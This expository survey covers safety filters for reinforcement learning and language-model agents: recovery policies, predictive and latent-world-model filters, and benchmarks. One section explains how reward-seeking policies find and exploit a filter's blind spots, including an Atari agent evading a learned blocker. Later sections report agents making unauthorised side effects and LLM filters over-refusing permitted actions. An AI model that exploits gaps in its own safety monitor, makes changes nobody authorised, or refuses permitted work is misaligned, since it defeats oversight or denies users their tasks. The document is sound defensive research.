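Suppose the task policy proposes to hold speed near the wall, but the filter brakes instead, and the car slows and earns little reward. The training program can store this outcome under either action. If it stores the executed action, braking, the record describes the physics correctly, but the policy doesn't learn that its proposal led to braking, so it may keep proposing to hold speed. If the program stores the proposed action, the policy learns that trying to hold speed here earns little reward.

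Recovery RL trains the task policy on proposed actions, but it trains the critic and recovery policy on executed actions because both must reflect the true physics. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the task policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed the task.

Whether to store the policy's proposed action or the action executed after filtering also depends on the learning algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's own actions. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so they can store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert to learn from.

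Training can also penalize the agent when the filter blocks an action. Zhang and colleagues add no penalty because their recovery policy ignores the task and so tends to earn little reward anyway. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a multiple of the squared difference between the proposed and executed actions. This penalty is small for a slight correction and large for a full override, whereas a constant penalty would be the same for both. With an imperfect filter, either kind of penalty also applies to safe actions that the filter wrongly blocks, so the policy can learn to avoid safe states.

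### Does filtering cost final performance?

A perfect filter need not lower the best safe performance a task policy can reach, as Hsu and colleagues showed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also proves that algorithms which converge in ordinary environments converge behind such a filter, so training can reach that performance. The filter acts as part of the task policy's environment, and every safe action still has its normal effect.

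The proof also requires the filter to stay the same throughout training. Recovery RL breaks this condition because its critic and recovery policy keep changing, which changes the environment the task policy learns in. Zhang and colleagues freeze both for this reason, but any mistakes in the filter then go uncorrected.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues tested learned filters, which only approximate the ideal filter, on a simulated car. The final returns matched or exceeded those from ordinary training and from a standard method that limits average failures. In a task that involved driving fast around a circle inside a walled square, one of the filters also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on actions that lead into the wall.

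*FAITH* retained 97% of the unfiltered return in a humanoid walking task, with a safety rate of 99.95%. But in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from the filter's training objective left the filter safe but more restrictive than necessary, which reduced task performance.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of training behind a filter on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without a violation. The full method filtered actions, penalised corrections and started every episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. All returns in this table are out of a possible 250:

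| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty (0.1) | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

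Filtering during training clearly prevented violations, but its effect on final performance was small. The best filtered result was 214.1, against 210.3 for the best policy trained without a filter, each with a standard deviation of about 14. In real drone flights, the return rose from 263.5 for the plain baseline to 316.1 out of 375, but a policy trained with only a violation penalty reached 311.7.

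In simulation, each training step took about five times as long with the full method, but the drone needed far fewer steps. The versions that combined filtering with safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than standard training. Needing fewer steps matters most on a real drone, where flights cost more than computing time.

### Removing the filter after training

The drone table shows that a policy can come to depend on its filter. With a correction penalty of 1, removing the filter cut the return from 214.1 to 31.2. A penalty of 10 reduced this dependence, and removing the filter left the average return unchanged, but the drone still violated its limits.

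Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a more extreme case in teams of simulated robots. A policy trained behind a filter with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. They give two reasons. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the policy may overvalue those proposals because it never trains on their consequences. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the policy has little data on recovering from them.

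A designer may still want to remove the filter because it is slow. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter took 16.9 ms per decision for 20 robots, a third of the time available, while the policy needed 0.6 ms per robot. To prepare the policy to run without the filter, they train it only on executed actions. They also compute what the filter would do in artificial near-collision states, which no robot has to enter, and train the policy to copy it.

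Policies trained with the new method that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. An earlier method, which relies on a modified reward, led to collisions in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. Policies trained with the new method that observed the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3%. The researchers also prove a bound on the chance of collision for robots with simple dynamics, but it holds only if the artificial states cover the states the policy encounters in use. Their filter came from known equations, but a policy that copied a learned filter would also copy its failures to detect danger.

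### How reward-seeking finds a filter's blind spots

A filter's miss rate depends on which hazards the task policy proposes, and training changes the proposals. Suppose a race track has 100 corners where cutting across the grass saves time but can wreck the car. The filter recognises this hazard at 99 corners and misses it at one. A new policy tries to cut every corner equally often, so the filter misses 1% of the attempts. Blocked attempts save no time, so the policy gradually stops making them. Cutting the one unblocked corner succeeds often enough to be worth repeating, and the policy learns to do it on every lap. The filter hasn't changed, but it now misses 100% of the hazards proposed.

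This happens even though the task policy does not represent the filter or have a goal of evading it. In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent exploited a blocker trained on human interventions in this way.

The pressure on the task policy depends on how failure affects its reward. If a crash ends the episode and forfeits later reward, the policy can learn to avoid the gap, but only after crashing there. A small risk of a crash may still be worth taking for a large gain. In some tasks, ending the episode is an advantage. In Recovery RL's block task, the agent receives −1 per step until it lifts the block, and a violation ends the episode with no further penalty. An agent that topples a block after five steps therefore scores −5, while one that works carefully for 20 steps without lifting the block scores −20.

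Separating safety from reward adds to the problem. When the filter fails to block an unsafe action, little else discourages a policy trained only on reward from taking it.

One remedy is to keep training the critic on the agent's experience, as Recovery RL does. The critic can then learn to block dangerous actions it used to allow, but only after the agent has failed at least once. Penalising the policy when the filter corrects its actions keeps it away from actions that the filter blocks, and perhaps from nearby hazards that the filter would miss. The penalty has no effect on a hazard that the filter confidently allows, because there is no correction to penalise.

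*FAITH* aims to reduce gaps in the filter by broadening its training data. It keeps old unsafe and near-boundary experience, sometimes lets the backup policy act during data collection, and trains the filter on random actions as well as those the task policy has proposed. Without the random actions, the filter may be unreliable when the task policy changes and proposes different actions. However, random actions cannot cover every combination of state and action, and the task policy may still find gaps after the designers have stopped looking for them.

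Another remedy is to simulate each proposed action followed by the fallback. A study by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues compared two filters with the same kind of learned fallback. The filter that relied on the critic's score let some violations through, while the one that used simulation had none in either task across five training runs. Simulation catches errors in the critic and the fallback before the car moves, if it predicts the car's motion accurately.

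## Model-predictive safety filters

A model-predictive safety filter searches for a safe manoeuvre instead of testing one fixed fallback such as full braking. At every step, it uses a model of the machine to look for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or something close to it, and ends somewhere safe. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents such a filter for reinforcement learning, which works with any task policy and with a model learned from data. The method comes from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again.

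### The optimisation problem

Let x be the current state and u_task the action that the task policy proposes. The filter chooses N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, by solving this problem:

minimise ‖u_task − u₀‖, subject to

- x₀ = x
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) at every step
- x_i ∈ X and u_i ∈ U at every step
- x_N ∈ S

The model f predicts the next state. X contains the states within the safety limits, and U contains the actions the machine can perform (the car cannot brake harder than 8 m/s²). S is the terminal safe set. For every state in S, the designers already have a controller that keeps the machine within its limits forever. For the car, S could contain every state in which it is stopped short of the wall, and the controller would keep the brakes on.

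The machine executes only u₀. If some valid plan starts with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action from which it can still plan a safe path.

Suppose the car is 26 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the task policy proposes to hold speed. The filter in the earlier example switched to full braking, which stopped the car 1 m short of the wall. The optimisation finds a gentler first action, braking at about 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second, and plans full braking after that, which stops the car right at the wall. The smallest correction uses up all the spare distance, so a designer who wants a margin has to include that margin in X.

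### When the filter finds no new plan

Suppose the filter finds a 20-step plan and the machine executes the first action. If the model is exact, the other 19 actions still lead to S without breaking a limit. The machine therefore has a 19-step plan to follow even if no new 20-step plan exists.

When the full problem has no solution, the filter solves it again with a horizon of 19 steps, then 18 if the full problem fails again at the next time step, and so on. It may depart from the old plan if another path allows an action closer to the proposed one. If the horizon reaches zero, the machine is in S and the known controller takes over. Whenever a full-length plan exists again, the filter returns to normal operation.

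A full-length plan may stop existing because Wabersich and Zeilinger require the controller for S only to keep the machine within the limits, so the machine may leave S. A stricter definition requires the controller to keep the machine inside S. The filter can then always extend the old plan by one step, so with an exact model a new full-length plan always exists.

### Leaving room for model error

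After one step with a slightly wrong model, the machine is not quite where the plan put it, and the remaining actions might now break a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore plan with limits that are tighter than the real ones, and they tighten them more for states further ahead. For a state i steps ahead, each limit is scaled by 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε · (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

The constant ε sets the tightening for the first step. The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can return the machine to a planned path. In each step, a suitable controller could reduce a measure of the squared distance from the path to at most ρ times its previous value.

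In their experiment, ε is 0.02 and ρ is 0.99. √ρ is about 0.995 and (√ρ)²⁰ is about 0.904, so ε₂₀ = 0.02 × 0.0956 / 0.00501 = 0.38. The limits are 2% tighter one step ahead, 20% tighter after ten steps and 38% after 20.

This schedule makes room for corrections. A state that was five steps ahead is only four steps ahead after the machine moves one step, so its limit relaxes from 1 − ε₅ to 1 − ε₄. If the model error in each step is small enough, this extra room covers the resulting deviation, and a corrected version of the old plan still satisfies the new limits. The proof requires only that a controller capable of making these corrections exists, and the filter never has to compute it because it replans at every step.

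Tightening can rule out long plans. With these constants, it exceeds 100% at step 58, so no plan of that length can satisfy the limits. With ρ = 0.5, meaning feedback works much faster, it would never exceed 7%.

A single error bound for the whole state space would have to cover the model's largest errors, so the filter also restricts plans to states and actions where the model's estimated error is small. This region grows as the agent collects data.

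Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the machine stays within all its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, under these conditions:

- The designers know a terminal safe set and a controller for it.
- Feedback can bring the machine back towards any nearby planned path at the rate ρ.
- With the chosen probability, the true model error stays within the estimated range at every step, and this range changes smoothly between neighbouring states.
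- The permitted error is small enough for the chosen tightening.
- The first planning problem has a solution.

The third condition is the hardest to check for a learned model because the estimate must hold in states the agent has not yet visited. The theorem also guarantees only that a small enough error bound exists for each ε. Calculating that bound requires constants that engineers may not know, so the researchers chose the values for their experiment by simulation.

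### The pendulum experiment

The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180. It had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, so it could overshoot the top by only 5 degrees. The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly. The task policy pushed at full power one way and then the other, and its only learned parameter was when to reverse.

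The model started with a little data from near the hanging position. The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of hanging and speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and its controller switched the motor off. A pendulum released at 30 degrees passes the bottom faster than 30 degrees per second, so it briefly leaves the set, but it stays well within the angle limits.

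Tightening narrowed the allowed angles considerably. Ten steps ahead, a plan had to keep the pendulum between about −48 and 149 degrees, and after 20 steps the pendulum had to be within about 19 degrees of hanging. It could still pass through higher angles early in a plan if it could return within the later limits in time.

After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the upright position without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke the limits without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. This shows that the method can work while the model is still being learned, but the system has only two state variables and a very simple task policy.

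### Racing and drifting

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, ran the filter on a real 1:28-scale car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter made a new plan 80 times a second, each covering 60 steps, or three quarters of a second. Its model used standard equations for a car and its tyres, with no learned part.

The racing car's terminal set contains states close to driving along the centre line at a constant speed, because the car would lose most of its speed if every plan had to end with it stopped. A simple steering and throttle rule keeps the car in this set. The researchers calculated the largest such set they could for a range of bends. They then searched 1,000 times, from random starting points, for a state from which the rule would let the car leave the set, and found none.

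In one experiment, a human driver deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall, and the filter kept the car on the track. In another, a neural network learned to drive by copying an expert controller. At first its steering would have cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly, but after a few rounds of training the filter made almost no large corrections.

These are good results for a fast vehicle at the limit of its grip, but they come from demonstrations, with no count of failures over many laps. The guarantee also does not strictly hold where one bend joins another. The researchers weakened it further by making the track limits and the terminal set soft constraints, which the solver can violate for a large penalty when it finds no other solution.

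*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter with reinforcement learning to make a simulated car drift, or slide sideways through a bend under control. The task policy proposes how sharply the car should turn, and the filter adjusts the proposal to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path. The mean heading error was 42% lower with the filter than without it, and the mean distance from the path was 26% lower. Training took 19 hours with the filter and 17 hours without it.

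Early in training, the filter made large corrections but did not keep the car within its limit. Errors built up until the car was more than 5 m from the path and the episode ended. Two features of the design could explain this. The plans have no terminal set, so a plan can satisfy every limit for ten steps and still end in a state from which the car cannot recover. The filter's model also treats the car's speed, sideways slip and rotation as constant throughout each plan, which is a poor assumption when a drift goes wrong.

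### Planning with an ensemble of neural networks

Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum model was a weighted sum of simple terms, which is easy to analyse but too limited for many machines. Neural networks can model more complicated motion, but a planner makes their errors more dangerous because it searches for any path that the model predicts will satisfy the limits. Researchers call this problem model exploitation. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a car can stop in 5 m, the planner can approve a dangerous action.

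*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with a filter called UPSi. It uses five neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and how much random noise to expect. The predictions should agree where the networks have enough data, so UPSi measures epistemic uncertainty by how much they disagree.

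UPSi compares the disagreement with the noise. For each state variable, it computes

certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

and averages the results. If the noise variance is 0.010 and the disagreement variance 0.001, the certainty is 0.91. If both are 0.010, it is 0.5. The certainty constraint requires every step of a plan to score above a threshold, which was 0.9 for the pendulum and drone and 0.7 for the cart-pole. The first plan would pass at 0.9 and the second would fail.

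The filter must also allow for noise, so UPSi calculates a reachable set for each planned step, which contains every state the machine might be in by then. It represents each set as an ellipsoid around the planned state. To get the next ellipsoid, it carries the current one forward through the model, adds the expected noise and enlarges the result to cover the error from approximating the model as linear. Every ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last must also lie within the terminal set. This serves the same purpose as Wabersich and Zeilinger's tightening, but the margin depends on the noise along the planned path.

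Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every reachable state if, wherever certainty is high, the networks never underestimate the noise and have negligible error on average. The proof also requires smooth dynamics with known bounds. In a test on a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), all 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the ellipsoids. For this test, the researchers supplied the true bounds and trained the networks on plenty of data.

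They then tested UPSi during reinforcement learning on a simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone, with eight training runs each. The drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. They compared UPSi with XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also plans with an ensemble but has no certainty constraint. UPSi led to fewer violations, most clearly on the cart-pole and drone, and the agents earned about as much reward as without a filter.

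| System | Filter | Training steps with no plan found | Actions changed after training | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| | XMPSC | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cart-pole | UPSi | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| | XMPSC | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | UPSi | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |
| | XMPSC | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 s |

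Each range spans the lowest to the highest figure among the training runs. UPSi changed most of the drone's actions, but the table doesn't show how many of those actions were safe. Many changes may also have been tiny, since the filter makes the smallest correction it can.

The tested version drops assumptions and safeguards that the guarantee needs. It ignores the error from approximating curved motion, leaves out the feedback that keeps the ellipsoids small, applies the certainty constraint only to the centre of each ellipsoid and lets the solver break limits with a large penalty. For the drone, the researchers sized the ellipsoids to hold only 40% of the predicted spread of states. They acknowledge that their simplifications break the formal guarantees, so the evidence for this version is the lower number of violations on three simulated systems.

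### What limits these filters

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle. A real drone, unlike a simulated one, cannot wait 10 seconds for a computation to finish. The racing filter ran fast enough for a real car, using known equations and a specialised solver. UPSi came close to practical speeds only on the pendulum, at up to 25 decisions a second.

Solving time also varies from step to step, which makes it hard to guarantee an answer by a deadline. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solver with a neural network that runs a fixed number of solver-like iterations, around ten, and learns its settings by trial and error. In the paper's simulations, the learned filter was safer, faster and less intrusive than a conventional predictive filter. The paper also gives a test that can certify the learned filter, but the test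 applies only to linear systems with known equations and assumes the network runs until it reaches the exact solution.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) also trains a filter in advance. In a real vehicle with a human driver, the filter slowed the vehicle before a bend and corrected the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) near the edge of the track.

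Solvers can also fail to find a plan that exists. With realistic equations of motion, the optimization problem usually has many local minima, and a solver that starts near one may never reach a better one. The filter can follow the rest of its last plan when the solver fails occasionally, but that plan eventually runs out. In the tested version of UPSi, the drone's plans have nine steps, and if the solver fails nine times in a row, the filter passes the task policy's action unchecked. It does this instead of switching to the terminal set's original controller because the set grows during training, and that controller may not work everywhere in the larger set.

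A filter that stays close to a single proposal can also leave the machine stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car that could park in any of four places, with a wall blocking the way to those its policy preferred. An ordinary predictive filter stopped the car at the wall, and it parked in none of 50 trials. Their filter includes all four of the policy's planned routes in one optimisation. In 100 trials, half with the wall and half without, the car parked 98 or 99 times, depending on the horizon, and had no collisions.

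Designing the terminal set takes expertise, and the set can make the filter too cautious. An action passes only if the machine can get back to the set within the horizon, so a small set or a short horizon rules out safe actions. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) describes using a single resting state as the set, which is easy to design but leaves fewer states from which the filter can find a plan. The paper also describes a design with no terminal set, which requires a long enough horizon and a machine that is easy enough to control near its target. Jun and Joa also leave out the set, but their simulated car can stop within a single step, so it always has a safe way to end a plan.

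Finally, the filter enforces only the limits that someone has written as formulas. A lane limit, for example, doesn't stop a driver from weaving between the edges of the lane. Milios and colleagues therefore add a constraint that makes the car settle onto its intended path, and they show that it works in a simulated double lane change. Like safety margins, such formulas are hard to write when the filter has only camera images.

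## Filters that run in a learned world model

An engineer can write a track limit as a formula, but a spill is much harder to define this way. Suppose a robot arm must lift an open bag of candy without spilling any. The formula would need the position of every piece, but the cameras cannot see inside the bag. A predictive filter would also need equations for how the plastic folds and the candy slides. Yet anyone can tell from a photograph whether there is candy on the table. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a latent safety filter, which needs only this judgement from people and learns the rest from recordings.

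### How the filter is built

The filter relies on a learned world model, which predicts what follows from an action. One network, the encoder, compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Both networks learn from recordings of the robot's camera images and actions.

Nakamura and colleagues then add the safety parts:

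1. People label recorded images as failed or safe. A classifier learns to give safe latents a positive number and failed ones a negative number, which serves as the safety margin.
2. A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model. It starts from the latent of a recorded image, tries actions and reads the classifier's margin for each predicted latent. The discounted safety Bellman equation turns these margins into a safety value, and the same training produces a safe policy.
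3. At run time, the world model predicts the latent that would follow the proposed action, and the safe policy takes over if that latent's safety value is below the threshold.

The practice in the second step spills no candy. However, the filter can prevent only failures that the world model can predict, so the recordings must include some real failures. Long predicted sequences also drift away from anything in the recordings, so the researchers stopped each sequence after 25 steps in their first experiment.

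### A car, three blocks and a bag of candy

The first test was a simulated car that had to steer around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent filter received an image and the car's heading, and its world model had learned from 2,000 drives with random steering. The filter judged about 1.4% of the unrecoverable states safe and 2.7% of the recoverable ones unsafe. For a filter trained in the same way on the car's true position, these error rates were 5% and 1%. From 250 states where escape was possible, the latent filter's safe policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, and the true-position filter's policy avoided it 246 times.

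The researchers also trained a world model on drives that never turned right. The resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, so here the missing data led to false refusals.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against all contact would have been too strict. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

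The researchers compared the filter with a critic that estimates the probability of failure, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' method. Both used the same world model and classifier. These are the results from 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Probability critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
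| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the critic's threshold kept the arm from doing most of its work and prevented few additional failures. The latent filter blocked less of the work and prevented more failures, though the arm still toppled a block in one run out of five.

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers deliberately trained a bad task policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in four, and three of those spills were a single piece. A good task policy spilled one piece in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

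The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With the Classic bag, it intervened before the spill but could not stop it. The researchers suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the prediction network had learned only how Skittles bags move. Missing data led to spills here and to false refusals in the car experiment, so a designer cannot assume that a filter will err towards refusing actions when it lacks data.

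### Smoother corrections

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* tests a filter that changes an action only as much as necessary, since preventing a spill does not by itself get the bag lifted. The paper also explains why the original safety value is a poor guide for this filter. The output of a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels jumps from clearly safe to clearly failed, and the safety value has the same jump. Almost every action therefore gets the same high score until the last moment, so the filter cannot identify which small correction would help.

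To fix this with the same labels, the researchers take points on straight lines between safe and failed latents during training and penalise the classifier if its output changes too steeply there. In a simulated car task, this cut the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. They also train the critic on equal amounts of data from the safe policy and a task policy, so that its training data includes the actions it will have to evaluate.

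At run time, the filter draws thousands of candidate actions. From those that preserve a set fraction of the current safety value, it picks the one closest to the proposed action. The critic scores 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms. Running candidates through the world model instead exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates.

The researchers tested this on the bag of candy in 60 trials per filter:

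| Filter | Spilled | Left the bag on the table | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safe policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest correction, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest correction, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but those trials stalled instead. With the smoothed version, 12 trials still stalled, all from the same starting position, where the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

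### When the latent leaves out the danger

A filter that runs on a latent can use only the information the encoder keeps, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent, the filter treats them alike at any threshold. The image itself may also lack the information needed to tell them apart, and then no encoder can recover it.

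In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built two kitchen-like tasks to study safety constraints that a robot can only partly observe. In one, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary colour camera shows some melting but not the temperature, so the robot cannot tell whether it is already failing, a problem the researchers call an estimation gap. A filter that also had a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

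The colour-only filter intervened at a lower temperature on average than the thermal one, so late intervention did not cause its failure. Because it lacked temperature data, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, and its safe policy therefore mostly left the pan on the hotplate.

To find such gaps before deployment, the researchers measure how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an image removes. If Y is the label and X the image, this share is

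(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate the share with a simple classifier on the encoder's output, and get 0.22 for the colour camera and 0.80 for the thermal one. Plain accuracy differed much less (87% against 97%), since a classifier can score well by getting the more common label right.

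Their remedy was to use the thermal camera only during training, when the world model received colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal ones too. Without a thermal camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still contained no more information about temperature than before, so the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than one with a thermal camera. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the pan, but not how hot the pan was.

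In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill counted as a failure. The camera can show a spill once it has happened but not whether the bottle is full, so spills are hard to predict from images alone. The colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% before more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

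The researchers then reset the thresholds by conformal calibration, using 50 recorded spills to choose values meant to let through about 12% of spills. The colour-only filter now had to block any movement with a predicted risk of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%. In the next tests, each filter let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials. Calibration had corrected the misses, but the colour-only filter's lack of touch data now led to false refusals. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, it blocked the movement in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for the filter with touch.

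Optimistic predictions can cause a safety filter to miss danger even when the latent state contains the right information. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) therefore train the filter against pessimistic but plausible predictions in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*.

### The same filter around a language model

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as clicking a button, buying an item or running a command. The model's latent is its internal representation of the text so far. Bajcsy and Fisac argued in 2024 that a safety filter could run on this latent as well. They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, which the agent must treat as limits and not trade against other goals.

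Bajcsy and Fisac treat a conversation with a chatbot as a game in which the user's next move is uncertain. Control engineers often assume the worst possible move, but a chatbot that did so could hardly say anything, because some user could misuse almost any answer. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using generative models of human behaviour to narrow the range of user responses the filter must guard against. They leave open how pessimistic those models should be.

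Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a working version called ReGuard. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the safety Bellman equation, so that it both scores proposed actions and generates safer ones. In the main test, an agent reads a text description of a road with obstacles and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The researchers compared ReGuard with larger models that they simply instructed to act as safety filters:

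| Filter | Misses | False refusals | Goal reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 44% | 1% | 77% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 8% | 94% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 77% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 42% | 58% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95% | 3% | 23% |

The last column shows how each model did when its own recovery actions controlled the car throughout. A filter that used the true positions of the car and obstacles reached 85%. ReGuard's miss rate is high because an action counts as a hazard if ReGuard's own recovery policy then fails to save the car, and ReGuard overestimates how well it can recover. A critic that assumes perfect braking carries the same risk. GPT-5 missed few hazards, but only because it labeled nearly everything unsafe.

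The study also shows why refusal is a poor fallback. A classifier trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a recovery policy hardly improved the results, because the alarms often came too late for recovery.

In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 55% to 25% of drives, but only from 68% to 57% when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only whether it could persuade the driver.

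### Predicting what a click will do

The driving agent had three possible actions and a failure set that a formula could describe. In web and office software, no formula describes the failures, and an agent can type any text or run any command, so a filter cannot compare all the alternatives. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction (2026)* describes an agent that proposes several actions and uses a language model to predict the page each would lead to. A second model rates the predicted pages. If no action scores high enough, the agent must propose new ones, whereas earlier designs forced it to take one of the bad options.

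Other systems use such predictions specifically for safety. *SeerGuard (2026)* predicts the next screen on a phone and judges the risk before the agent taps. *SafePred (2026)* predicts the short-term and long-term risks of actions on a computer and compares them with a written safety policy. An analysis of its failures found that its performance was limited by the quality of its reasoning and of that policy.

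The policy matters because people do not agree in advance on what counts as failure. Sending an email, unlike spilling candy, is a failure only if the user did not want it. *Task Success Is Not Enough (2026)* tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent caused side effects that nobody had authorised, such as changing the wrong record. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% still included an unauthorised change, so a filter that predicted only task success would have missed those changes.

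A correct prediction can also omit what matters. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, give the example of an agent about to install an update from an unverified source. A world model correctly predicts that the update will install successfully but doesn't mention the source. Human judges found 86% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models plausible. In the cases that called for intervention, the same models' predictions included only 23–38% of the facts that should have decided whether to intervene. The temperature was similarly missing in the wax experiment, but here the models were given the information and left it out of their predictions.

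Hu and colleagues' benchmark has three correct answers. The agent should execute an action that the policy permits, block one that it prohibits, and ask the user when permission is unclear. Asking is a fallback that a robot arm in mid-swing rarely has. These are results on 300 cases:

| Model | Misses | Permitted actions passed | Asked when it should | Blocked when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
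| GPT-5.6 | 11.3% | 100% | 14.6% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9% | 95% | 4.9% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 98% | 14.6% | 95.5% |
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Two fine-tuned models combined | 0% | 100% | 92.7% | 91.8% |

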